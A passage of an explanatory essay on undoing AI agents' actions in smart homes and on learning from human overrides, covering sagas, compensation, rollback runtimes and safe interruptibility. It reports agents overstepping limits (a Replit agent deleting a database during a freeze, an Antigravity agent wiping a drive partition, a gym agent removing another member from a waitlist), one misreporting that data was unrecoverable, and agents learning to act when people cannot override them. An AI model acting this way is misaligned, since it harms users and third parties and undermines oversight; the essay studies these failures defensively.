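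An inverse action reverses one change with an opposite command. The agent has to record which device it changed, the old value and the new value. It can then follow "set to 27 °C" with "set to 24 °C" and leave the schedule alone. Without the old value it would have to guess, because "set to 27 °C" looks the same in a log whether the house was at 24 or 25 °C before.

Some commands only seem to have an inverse. In an example from NICTA (2013), an Australian research institute, starting a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) doesn't fully reverse stopping it, because the machine may come back with a different network address. NICTA proposes listing the properties that matter and checking, before running anything, whether the planned operations can restore them. The energy agent would need to restore the setpoint and any hold, but not the time of the last change.

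Compensation is for actions that nobody can reverse. A refund returns the money but leaves the charge on the statement, and someone who receives an apology for an email still has the email. To make compensation possible, the agent must record whom the action affected, what they lost or received, and a reference, such as a payment number, that identifies the transaction.

### Sagas

A database normally treats a group of changes as one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. This works badly for long tasks, because other users may have to wait until the whole group finishes. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long task into short transactions and pairs each one with a compensating step. If steps 1 to 4 succeed and step 5 fails, the software runs the compensations for steps 4, 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

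*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. The user has paid for a trip that can't go ahead. A saga would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. For example, if an agent creates a folder and puts a file in it, it has to take the file out before it can safely remove the folder.

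The drawback of a saga is that other people can see the task half done and act on what they see. By the time the agent cancels the room, the hotel may have turned another guest away. Compensating steps can also cause damage. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes first testing every plan, including its compensating steps, in an isolated environment.

### A repair visit that nobody approved

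Suppose the energy agent also arranges maintenance. It decides that the air conditioner is failing and takes five steps to have a technician come that afternoon. At 15:05 a resident comes home and objects, because nobody had agreed to the repair.

| Step | Type of undo | What the agent must have recorded | How it unwinds the step | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moves the technician's quote from "New" to "Approved" | Inverse | Both folders | Moves the file back | Nothing, unless somebody acted on it |
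| 2. Moves the visit in the calendar from Thursday at 10:00 to today at 15:00 | Inverse | Both times | Restores Thursday | Any plans the family changed |
| 3. Emails the technician to accept | Compensation | The recipient and the message | Sends a correction | The technician may have set off or turned down other work |
| 4. Charges an $80 deposit to a card | Compensation | The payment reference and the amount | Requests a refund | Some days without the money, and perhaps a fee |
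| 5. Unlocks the back door at 14:50 | Inverse | That the door was locked, and when it opened | Locks the door | Anyone who came in during those 15 minutes |

A saga, which runs a compensating action for each completed step, would lock the door, request the refund, send the correction, restore the calendar and move the file. The log could then list five successful reversals even though the technician was still outside and a stranger was in the kitchen. A good undo report would list the effects that remain as well as what the agent did.

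Undoing the steps in strict reverse order would also put the refund before the email, even though the technician is already on the way. Neither step depends on the other, so the agent should send the email first.

Restoring a snapshot of the household's files and calendar could reverse steps 1 and 2, but not the email or the payment, which are on other people's systems. Rubrik, a security company, launched a snapshot-based "rewind" for agents in August 2025. Devvret Rishi, Rubrik's general manager for AI, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo (*How reversible is an agentic mistake*, 2026).

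Restoring the agent's own memory can make matters worse, because an agent that returns to its state before step 3 has no record of having sent the email or charged the card and may do both again. *Always-On Agents* lists such duplicates among the ways these systems fail.

#### Permission to undo

The safest way to stop an agent begins with revoking its access, but this also prevents the agent from undoing its own actions, for example by requesting a refund or locking a door. *Always-On Agents* found no work that measured how well a system undoes its actions after its authority has lapsed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission to take an action should include permission to compensate for it later.

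In a house, separate software could hold the permission to undo the agent's actions. It could lock the door but not unlock it, and request refunds but not make payments. A resident could then cut off the agent completely and still have a working undo button.

### When somebody has changed things since

Suppose the agent raised the setpoint from 24 to 27 °C at 16:00, and a resident turned it down to 25 °C at 16:40. At 17:00 another resident, who hasn't noticed the second change, taps "undo". The program will set 22 °C if it subtracts the three degrees the agent added, or 24 °C if it restores the old value. Either way, it overwrites the choice the first resident made 20 minutes earlier.

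The program can avoid this by comparing the current value with the one the agent set. If the thermostat is still set to 27 °C, the program can restore 24 °C. If it is set to anything else, somebody has probably changed it, and the program should leave the setting alone or ask.

Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, applies this method to files. According to *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the software records a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, whenever the agent writes to a file with its file tools. During a restore, it keeps any file whose current hash doesn't match the recorded one and lists it as a "hand-edit". A separate option overwrites those files too. Hermes also takes a snapshot before restoring, so the user can reverse the restore.

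This protection fails if Hermes has no record of the agent's writes, for example because the checkpoints date from before the feature existed. Hermes then restores everything and overwrites the user's edits, even though the user didn't request it. Skipping files can also leave a project with a combination of file versions that never existed before, such as a settings file from today and a program from yesterday that can't read it.

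Checking that an entry is still as the agent left it doesn't catch every conflict. If the agent moves the technician's visit away from Thursday morning and a resident then books a dentist's appointment for that time, the visit's entry is unchanged, but moving it back would create a clash. The program therefore also has to check whether people have made plans that depend on the change. The same difficulty arises between agents, and the *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* warns that reversing one agent's work may require coordination with any others that acted at the same time.

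### What file checkpoints leave out

Hermes can save a snapshot automatically before the agent edits a file or runs a command that might destroy something, such as deleting, moving or overwriting. But the feature is off by default. Nous Research explains that most users never restore anything and that the copies take up a lot of space over time. Even with the feature on, Hermes makes at most one snapshot per folder in each turn of the conversation, and it leaves out a good deal:

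- files larger than 10 MB
- folders containing more than 50,000 files
- the root of the file system, the user's home folder and any folder that contains the home folder
- uncommitted work in a project stored inside another project
- files in a container, an isolated environment that many people use to run agents more safely

Most of these limits are reasonable ways to save time and disk space, but together they exclude some of the things people would most want back, such as a large video or an entire home folder. Hermes also keeps only 20 snapshots per project and, by default, deletes a project's snapshots once it has gone untouched for a week. That suits a programmer who notices a mistake within the hour, but not an ambient system, whose changes may go unnoticed for a month.

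If a snapshot fails, Hermes still lets the command run, so the user may find out that there is no copy only after the original is gone. A background agent would be safer if it refused to delete anything until a copy existed.

Users also need to know what an undo command reverses. In Hermes, "undo" rewinds the conversation but doesn't change the files, while "rollback" restores files and usually also removes the latest turn of the conversation. Someone who runs "undo" after a bad edit will still have that edit in their files, although Hermes lists the changed files if a checkpoint exists.

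### Agents that undo their own work

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early design for building undo into the agent runtime. It argues that people can often judge an action more easily by its result than by reading the code beforehand. Its runtime would therefore let the agent act and give the user a way to reverse the outcome. For example, it might copy an email before deleting it, in case the email service offers no way to recover it. Where an action can't be undone, *GoEX* proposes "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can access. A user might let an agent read email but not send it.

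GoEX was mainly a design with open questions. Later projects measured whether undo helps an agent do its job, and the clearest result comes from cloud computing.

#### Undo and retry

Researchers at the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM developed STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services without human help (Chen, Pan and colleagues, *STRATUS*, 2025). Before attempting a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system and a severity score, a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. It then runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the score. If the score has risen, an undo program reverses each command, starting with the most recent. STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume rather than deleting it.

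Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems, using the model GPT-4o. With both retries and undo, it solved nine. With only one attempt per problem, it solved two. With retries but no undo, so that each attempt began in whatever state the last one had left, it solved three. Retrying therefore helped little unless the agent could first undo its previous attempt. The sample is small, but the difference is large.

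The tests were also easier than real faults because restarting the failing part sometimes removed the artificial fault, whereas a real misconfiguration would usually survive a restart. In a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS again solved nine, but such restarts helped it in eight problems.

Chen and colleagues prove that STRATUS never leaves a system in a worse state than it found it, assuming that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that nobody else is making changes. They acknowledge that perfect undo is hard when an application has its own data or deals with outside services. The guarantee covers only the state after each attempt. In one of their examples, the severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15, so customers who tried to use the service in between would have found it worse.

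#### Taking the undo away from the model

Perera and colleagues argue that a language model shouldn't be responsible for reversing its own mistakes. Their system, RAC, adds a layer of ordinary software around the agent. The software logs each action before carrying it out, and records afterwards whether it succeeded. After a failure, it retries and then looks for another way to complete the step. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse, finds the compensating action for each entry ("cancel flight" for "book flight"), and fills in details such as the confirmation number.

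The experiments compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with recovery instructions, and SagaLLM, in which a language model plans the whole task and its compensations in advance. The most relevant tests involved failures that the task description hadn't mentioned. Each system had three attempts.

| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
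| Schedule jobs when machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs when a machine fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails, then cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RAC did best, but the numbers are very small, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it. SagaLLM carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations when it was given more time and computing power on the permanent-fault task. A system that undoes too much could be as disruptive as one that doesn't undo anything.

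The flight task is the only one of the three where the agent must reverse several successful actions. Those runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model. When Perera and colleagues switched to the more capable GPT-5.4, all four systems, including RAC, failed that task in all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to show that a stronger model makes undo worse, but they give no reason to expect a stronger model to solve the problem.

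RAC has another weakness that matters more for ambient systems. If it can't find a compensating action, it assumes that the original action had no side effects. In the repair-visit example, it might find nothing that reverses an email and leave the email out of the rollback. The software could still tell the resident that it had reversed four steps and that the email had gone out, even though, as Perera and colleagues point out, no compensation system can reverse an action that has no compensating action. RAC's published procedure also ends the rollback with an error report as soon as one compensation fails, so if the refund failed, the technician would never get the correction.

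#### Holding back what can't be undone

Newer runtimes are designed to delay the actions that are hardest to reverse. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into types and handles each type differently.

| Type of action | Example | What Atomix does |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a file | Acts at once, and reverses the change if the task fails |
| Reversible at a cost | Booking a refundable hotel room | Acts at once, and cancels if the task fails |
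| Bufferable | Writing to a local folder | Prepares the change and applies it at the end |
| Irreversible | Sending an email, transferring money or moving something physical | Holds the action until the rest of the task is ready |

In Atomix's travel example, the agent makes the reservations immediately, but the confirmation email stays in a queue. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

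In a test, Atomix sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that shouldn't have. This depends on someone classifying the action correctly, because an email tool mislabelled as "reversible" would send at once.

The team also deliberately made 30% of tool calls fail while an agent handled 30 customer service tasks, a far higher rate than they would expect in practice. With Atomix, the agent finished 17 tasks without leaving duplicates or half-done work. Saving the agent's state and replaying from there did almost as well, with 16, but replaying can't take back an email that has already been sent. With each of six other methods, including saga-style compensation alone, the agent finished between zero and two tasks.

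Atomix helped most when an action took effect but the confirmation was lost. If the bank takes the $80 deposit and the connection then drops, an agent that assumes the payment failed may charge the card again, or leave the payment out when it undoes the task. Atomix gives each action a unique key so that it can recognise a repeat. Dong's *Cordon* (2026) also holds back irreversible actions, and checks the whole sequence before releasing any of them.

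#### Objections that come after success

Most of these systems undo work when something goes wrong in the software. RAC reacts to errors and timeouts, and STRATUS reacts to a rising severity score. But a person may object to a task even if every step worked. Nothing failed when the agent arranged the repair visit, so Atomix would have released the email and unlocked the door as planned. Atomix also treats a task's reversible actions as final once the task has finished.

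To be useful to a resident, the runtime would have to keep its log and compensation details after a success, long enough for people to notice what was done. For a card payment, that could mean until the next statement. Delaying an irreversible action gives people a chance to veto it only if the agent tells them about it during the delay.

### Why physical effects are different

An undo in a house achieves more the earlier somebody asks for it. Suppose the cooling cuts out at 16:00 with the rooms at 24 °C, and that they warm by 1.5 °C an hour without it and cool by 2 °C an hour once it restarts. If nobody intervenes, the rooms reach 27 °C at 18:00, stay there until 19:00 and return to 24 °C at 20:30. That is about 8 degree-hours of extra heat, counting each degree above 24 °C for each hour it lasts. If a resident undoes the change at 17:00, the total is about 1.3.

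Undo therefore prevents most of the discomfort still to come, but it can't reverse what people have already felt. By 19:00 the undo button is no longer useful, because the agent was about to restore the setpoint anyway. Restoring a file next week, by contrast, works as well as restoring it today if nobody has needed it in between.

Cooling the house to 21 °C in the evening would bring the day's average back towards 24 °C, but it wouldn't make up for the afternoon's heat. A credit on the household's electricity bill might satisfy somebody who was merely uncomfortable, but it would mean much less to somebody the heat had made ill.

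An inverse action can also be dangerous in the physical world. Locking the back door restores the lock's earlier state, but it may shut out a resident who has just stepped into the garden without a key. A garage door that closes to undo an unwanted opening may come down on a car. Before reversing a physical action, a system needs to check what is there now, because its record covers only what was there before.

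The undo tests described above ran in software, such as simulated shops and emulated cloud services. Their success rates are a poor guide to how well an agent could undo its actions in a house, because nobody can save a copy of a room and the people in it.

### Replit: an undo that the agent said did not exist

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a company founder who had told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's admission that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". Lemkin wrote on social media at the time that the agent had also told him the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback anyway, and it worked.

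The false answer could have done more harm than the deletion. Someone who believes the data is gone may start rebuilding it by hand or let the real backup expire. A language model can produce a confident answer about backups without checking whether any exist. The platform should therefore show the available restore points on a page that the agent doesn't write.

### Antigravity: a deletion that skipped the recycle bin

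An agent in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, was supposed to clear one project's cache of temporary files. According to Wang and colleagues, it ran a command that deleted an entire partition of the user's drive. That kind of command bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Most computer users know the recycle bin as a form of undo. It works because ordinary deletion only moves a file. The agent used a different route that lacked this protection. Wang and colleagues conclude that undo is possible only if the operation preserves whatever is needed to reverse it, so an interface can't add undo afterwards. The deletion at PocketOS was similar because it removed the backups along with the database.

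STRATUS's rule of moving files to a backup volume would have helped here if the agent couldn't reach that volume. Hermes's checkpoints probably wouldn't have, because they skip the root of the file system and very large folders. The simplest protection is the damage confinement that Patil and colleagues proposed, since an agent clearing one project's cache doesn't need access to the rest of the drive.

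### The gym waitlist: a place that the agent could take but not return

Andrew Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products, set up an agent to book popular gym classes. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, he writes that the agent found flaws in the booking software that let it reserve classes months early and cancel other members' bookings. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the episode to 30 April 2026.

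Bird asked the agent whether it could move him up a waitlist, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. The agent tried removing the person in first place, and it worked. "So, you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it wrote. When Bird asked it to reverse this, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back".

The evidence for the failed undo is weaker than the coverage suggests. Bird's article doesn't mention it. The account comes from ABC News, and an August 2026 notice from ASD, Australia's cyber security agency, repeats ABC's report without independently confirming it. Information Age notes that some readers doubted the story because of Bird's job.

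If the account is accurate, the cancellation could be undone, but the agent had no authority to undo it. The software didn't check who was cancelling a booking, but it apparently did check who was adding one. Bird writes that the agent compared the faulty functions with others that enforced permissions correctly. It could have looked for a way to put the person back before removing them, but it tested the removal on a real member in a live system.

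Adding the member back might not have been enough, because a waitlist normally puts new entries at the end. The member would have needed to return to first place, with everyone else moving down. If a spot in the class had opened in the meantime, it would have gone to somebody else, and restoring the member's place wouldn't have recovered it.

The remaining option was to compensate the member who lost a place. Information Age reports that Bird later had the agent email the software provider about the flaw, which may protect other members but does not help that one. Only the gym could compensate them, perhaps with a guaranteed spot in the next class, and its staff would need to know whom the agent had removed.

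## What a system learns from being overridden

Undoing the afternoon's change doesn't alter the energy agent, which may raise the setpoint again on the next hot day. Some systems are designed to avoid this by learning from corrections. They treat an override as evidence of a bad decision, and often treat the absence of one as evidence of a good decision, but either inference can be wrong.

### Putting a price on a correction

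In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, turned a former schoolhouse near Boulder into a home that could control its own lights, fans, water heater and furnace. Mozer (1998) explains in *The Neural Network House* that few people want to program such a system, so it had to learn by watching the residents. When a resident changed a setting by hand, the software treated this as evidence that it had failed to meet their needs.

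Simply copying the residents' choices would have kept them comfortable but ignored the energy bill. Mozer's system instead tried to minimise a combined cost:

average cost = average over time of (discomfort cost + energy cost)

Mozer converted discomfort into dollars, the unit in which energy is already priced, using a "misery-to-dollars" factor that sets how much each override counts. He explored two ways of choosing the factor. One estimated the productivity residents lose when the system ignores their wishes, and the other adjusted the factor over several months according to how much they were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

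The factor determines how many objections the system will tolerate. Suppose the energy agent saves 60 cents by raising the setpoint if nobody overrides the change, and nothing if somebody does. If the agent counts an override as $2.40 of discomfort, the change pays off as long as the chance of an override is below 20%. If it counts an override as 60 cents, that threshold rises to 50%.

When Mozer tested the lighting controller in the house, it left the light off the first time someone entered a room. If the person turned the light on, the controller recorded a discomfort cost and chose the lowest brightness next time. It went one step brighter after each further correction, and usually found the dimmest level the person would accept within three or four visits. Later it occasionally tried a dimmer setting. If nobody complained, it lowered its cost estimate for that setting, and eventually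 chose the dimmer light by default.

This is a sensible way to learn about lighting, because the person is in the room and can see the lamp. Someone only passing through may still put up with a dim light. It is much less reliable for temperature, because a resident may be out, asleep or slow to notice the heat, and the formula then records zero discomfort.

### The visitor who became a routine

The Nest was the first thermostat with machine learning to reach the American mass market. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a Nest. Ten of the households also kept a diary for up to three weeks.

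One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat. The thermostat treated the change as a daily preference, and he could not teach it otherwise. Six months after saying that it worked well, he told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it."

Nine participants said the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours. Eight said the learning didn't work well. Most participants were technically skilled men who had chosen the device themselves, so other people in their homes may have found it harder to deal with. The study covers the 2012 version, but a guest who stays for a week would also meet the couple-of-days rule that Google describes.

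Some people changed how they corrected the thermostat once they realised that it was learning from them. One erased the schedule and limited himself to three adjustments a day. Another entered his schedule by hand so that the thermostat wouldn't learn from his family. A third, who had repeatedly pressed the device to signal that he was at home, suspected that he had taught it to stop detecting when he was out. He later decided that it was in the wrong place to detect movement.

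Mozer's formula leaves out this drawback of learning from overrides. If the system learns from each turn of the dial, a resident may stay uncomfortable rather than risk teaching it the wrong thing. The override then becomes less useful both as a control and as evidence of what the resident wants.

Yang and Newman propose "exception flagging", in which the system learns from ordinary adjustments but lets people mark the ones it should ignore. After an override, for example, the energy agent could offer the choices "just today", "until Sunday" and "every hot day". The resident is already at the thermostat, so the question doesn't interrupt them. But as Yang and Newman point out, people may not know at the time whether a change is an exception, and it isn't clear when to ask them to review it later.

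### One turn of the dial, several explanations

*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reviews 541 studies from engineering, psychology, sociology and design. It concludes that the same override can indicate a wrong prediction, a wish for more control, a compromise within the household, care for a vulnerable resident or a schedule the household can't afford. The review covers heating rather than cooling and doesn't estimate how common each explanation is.

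The explanations call for different responses. The table applies some of them to a resident who turns the energy agent's 27 °C setting back to 24 °C.

| Why the resident did it | What the agent should change | What would help to identify the reason |
|---|---|---|
| 27 °C is always too warm | Its limit for every hot day | The same correction on many ordinary days |
| A guest is staying | Its limit until the guest leaves | A calendar entry or a question |
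| Somebody is ill | Its limit at once, with no further tests | Usually only a person can say, and may prefer not to |
| The thermostat's reading doesn't match the room | The sensor's position or calibration | A thermometer where people sit |
| Two residents disagree | Nothing until they have settled it | A record of who made each change |
| The resident wants to decide | How it asks, not the temperature | Overrides that continue even when the temperature is right |

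More sensors would resolve only some of these cases. Korus-Du and colleagues note that a sensor can measure air temperature accurately and still miss heat that reaches a person from one side, such as from a sunny window. They also report that a sense of control can make conditions more acceptable before the room has changed. A better prediction won't satisfy a resident who overrides the system to feel in control.

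A wrong inference can be dangerous in winter. If a household keeps turning the heating down, a learning system may infer that the occupants prefer cool rooms when they can't pay for warm ones. Korus-Du and colleagues warn that people can mistake harmful underheating for successful energy saving. A system that made this mistake would keep the house cold automatically, even after the household could afford more heat.

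### Repairing a rule from the actions people reversed

An override can also help correct an ordinary written rule. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (Anik, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that many people need such help. Of the 190 Home Assistant forum discussions it examined, 129 were about rules that didn't work. Six existing checking tools detected at most 14 of those faults and repaired none. The difficulty may be greater than these figures suggest, because the sample included only discussions in which the person asking had accepted an answer.

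*Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes software that proposes repairs to a home's automation rules. A user first chooses a device and indicates whether an action happens too often or not often enough. The software then searches the home's history for signs of the problem. If someone reversed an automatic action within one minute, for example by closing a blind that had just opened, the software marks the action as a mistake. If someone performed the action by hand, it marks that moment as one when the rules should have triggered the action.

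Next it looks for changes to the rules that would each have fixed at least 30% of the marked cases. It can add or remove a condition, or write or delete a rule. It ranks the changes by how many mistakes they fix and how much other behaviour they alter, and the user picks one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 30 people, who all attempted the same five tasks in a simulated house. Ten repaired the rules by hand, ten used the software just described, and ten used a version in which they marked the mistakes themselves on a timeline. The table shows whether each version produced significantly better repairs than working by hand.

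| Fault | Visible at once? | Mistakes inferred from manual actions | Mistakes marked by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light turns on when it is already bright | Yes | Better | Better |
| Blind opens when it is dark outside | Yes | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Light turns on too late in winter | Yes | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Garage door sometimes stays open | No | No significant difference | Better |
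| Entrance gate sometimes stays open at night | No | No significant difference | Better |

Learning from manual actions helped little when people were asleep or elsewhere at the time of the mistake. For the entrance gate, the software didn't propose a correct repair in any of the ten sessions. For the garage door, it proposed a correct repair in five sessions, but only because of unrelated activity in the history. Marking mistakes on a timeline worked in both cases, but took about 11 minutes per task, compared with six for the automatic version and five by hand.

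Ten people per group is a small sample, and the researchers encouraged participants to reverse wrong actions, which residents won't always do. The one-minute limit would also work badly for a thermostat, because half of the people in Sharma's data who made a large correction took more than about 15 minutes. A longer limit would include more of these overrides, but also more changes unrelated to the automation.

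Asking a person to approve the repair gives some protection against a wrong inference. Suppose a resident overrides the energy agent on four afternoons, each above 35 °C and with a guest in the house. Either "not above 35 °C" or "not when there is a guest" would have prevented every override, and only the resident knows which is right. But people approve bad repairs and reject good ones. Participants rejected every correct proposal in 10 of the 100 sessions with the two tools, and they consulted the display of what a repair would have done in only nine sessions.

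### What silence is worth

Suppose that 20% of the energy agent's changes are unwelcome, that residents notice and veto half of those, and that they never veto a welcome one. Of 100 changes, residents veto ten and the other 90 go ahead. Ten of those 90 are unwelcome, so the absence of a veto lowers the chance that a change was unwelcome only from 20% to about 11%.

More generally, let u be the share of changes that are unwelcome and q the detection probability. If everyone who is able to veto an unwelcome change does so, then

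P(unwelcome, given silence) = u(1 − q) / (1 − uq)

With u at 20% and the 30-minute median used earlier for noticing a message, silence after a longer veto window tells the agent more.

| Veto window | q | Chance that a change was unwelcome, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 0% | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 11.1% |
| 60 minutes | 75% | 5.9% |
| 120 minutes | 94% | 1.5% |

A system that counts silence as approval would record 90 approvals and 10 objections in the original example. It would estimate that 10% of its changes are unwelcome, half the true figure.

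That error can lead it to act when it shouldn't. In the earlier example, a wanted change was worth 1 and an unwanted one −4, so acting without an answer made sense only if the person was more than 80% likely to want the change. Suppose residents want 75% of the changes and veto half of the rest. The system receives objections to 12.5% of its changes and counts the other 87.5% as welcome, so it acts by default. But when nobody has seen the notice, the chance that a change is wanted is still 75%, and acting loses 0.25 on average.

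#### Repeated silence

Further silent afternoons are evidence that a change is welcome only if residents have a new chance of noticing it each time. If that chance is 50%, and a change that is unwelcome once is unwelcome every time, the probability that it is unwelcome falls to 5.9% after two silent afternoons and 3.0% after three. But if half of the unwelcome changes occur in homes where nobody ever sees the notice, the probability stays at 11% after any number of silent afternoons. A system that treats each afternoon as new evidence would keep lowering its estimate, even for a resident who doesn't have the app.

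Yang and Newman found that participants paid less attention to the Nest's schedule and energy records once they were used to the thermostat. A learning system therefore records more periods without an override over time, but each becomes weaker evidence that the user is satisfied.

If the agent knew q, the detection probability, it could correct for this by dividing the veto rate by q. If people vetoed 10% of changes and q was 50%, the true figure would be 20%. Estimating q is difficult because the agent has to know who was at home, awake and aware of the change. *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events* (Tomat, Vellei and colleagues, 2022) left out occupancy data from Ecobee thermostats because some households hadn't shared it, and because motion sensors can both miss people and detect someone in an empty house. The agent could instead ask people about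 a small random sample of changes, including ones that nobody vetoed, and would learn more from one question a month than from a summer of unanswered notices.

### Learning to act when nobody will object

A system penalized for overrides can reduce them by choosing better temperatures or by acting when people are asleep.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In one example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot gets no reward when it is shut down, working outside brings an average of only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to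 keep it dry.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2016), presented this as a new approach to corrigibility. Some newspapers described it as a "big red button", but *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the difficulty is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the button.

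#### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, and update the estimate after every step. They differ in what they assume about the next step:

- Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best action available next
- Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the action that the agent actually takes next

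Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a person forces the agent to take a poor action, Sarsa uses that action's value to update its estimate for the previous step, while Q-learning uses the value of the best available action.

Suppose holding the house at 27 °C saves $1 in the afternoon or 60 cents at night. Residents immediately reverse 60% of the afternoon changes, which then save nothing, but they sleep through the night-time ones. Ignoring γ, Sarsa learns a value of 40 cents for the afternoon change and switches to the night. Q-learning's estimate for the afternoon change remains $1, so it keeps making that change. Sarsa avoids being overridden by acting while the residents are asleep, even though a hot bedroom may be worse for them.

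Sarsa needs only a small change to avoid this. It can update its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy rather than the one the person imposed.

An agent that plans perfectly around interruptions doesn't have this property. In another of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can earn 1 per step by using two places, or 0.9 per step by staying in one of them. People may interrupt it only in the other. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, using both places is worth 2 if nobody interrupts, and staying put is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, using both is worth less than 1.75, so the best plan is never to enter the place where people can interrupt.

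#### What the guarantee assumes

The proof for Q-learning relies on conditions that a house doesn't fully meet.

- The agent faces a finite number of situations and can get from any of them to any other. This rules out permanent harm, such as a resident's death from heatstroke.
- It tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The guarantee therefore concerns the long run and not next Tuesday.
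- Whether an interruption happens depends only on the current situation.
- The reward function is already correct.

The agent must also ignore some interruptions while it is learning, or it might never find out what happens without them. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, an interruption takes effect with probability 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in that situation and c is at most 1. With c at 1, the interruption fails one time in ten on the 100th visit and one time in a hundred on the 10,000th. A thermostat that learns mainly from hot afternoons could take more than one summer to reach 100 visits, and residents would reasonably consider it broken if it ignored their overrides that often. A smaller c makes failures rarer, but the agent then explores less.

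Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to ignore interruptions because they assume its reward function is already correct. That assumption matters most here. Mozer's system needed overrides because it hadn't yet learned what residents wanted. An energy agent fully indifferent to overrides would raise the setpoint every hot afternoon, let the resident turn it down, and learn nothing.

Designers may be able to combine the two approaches by treating an override as evidence of discomfort rather than as the penalty itself. The agent would use overrides, corrected for how likely people were to notice, to estimate how much 27 °C bothers them. Its reward would then fall by that amount whenever people were in a hot room, whether or not anyone touched the dial. The agent could no longer avoid the penalty by acting at 02:00, when everyone was asleep. This depends on a good estimate of discomfort, so the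 agent would still have to infer what each override meant.

### Predicting who will override

Utilities want fewer overrides, so they have a reason to predict who will make them. Demand response events commonly raise everyone's cooling setpoint by the same amount, between 2 and 6 °F (1.1 to 3.3 °C). *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* examines basing each occupant's change on a model of their behaviour and circumstances. It uses more than 151,000 interactions with Ecobee thermostats to predict how this would affect overrides and the size and reliability of the load reduction.

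Tomat and colleagues suggest designing events for different types of customer. They studied 1,509 summer events on 990 thermostats in Canada and the United States, and counted both people who changed the setpoint before an event and those who interrupted one. Customers knew about events a day ahead, so some cooled their homes beforehand. An ordinary override count misses these people, although they may have objected just as strongly.

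#### The case that prediction serves comfort

Tomat and colleagues point out that occupants can express discomfort during an event only by changing the setpoint. By the time they do so, they are already too warm. A model that predicts the override could spare them this discomfort by making a smaller change or ending the event earlier. Sarran and colleagues argue that tailored events could be more successful and affect comfort less.

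Other households might not notice a larger change, perhaps because their homes are well insulated or everybody is at work. Asking more of them and less of people at home with a baby could save the same power with less discomfort, and it would be fairer than giving every household the same three-degree change.

#### The case that it hides the objection

A model trained to predict overrides identifies the people likely to adjust the thermostat, who aren't necessarily the people who will suffer. In Sarran and colleagues' data, the main predictor of overrides was how often occupants normally changed their settings. Suppose a healthy person who adjusts the thermostat every day lives next door to a frail person who never touches it. The model would predict few overrides from the frail person, so a utility that minimised overrides would give that person the larger temperature increase.

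The utility could also choose hours when people are asleep, or use steps too small to notice. A program that only minimises predicted overrides may do this even if nobody intends it.

The table shows how two very different programmes could report the same improvement among 1,000 households. The numbers are invented.

| | Original events | More comfortable events | Less noticeable events |
|---|---|---|---|
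| Households that find the change unwelcome | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of those that notice and override | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Overrides | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Silent households that found it unwelcome | 100 of 900 | 50 of 950 | 150 of 950 |

#### Telling the two apart

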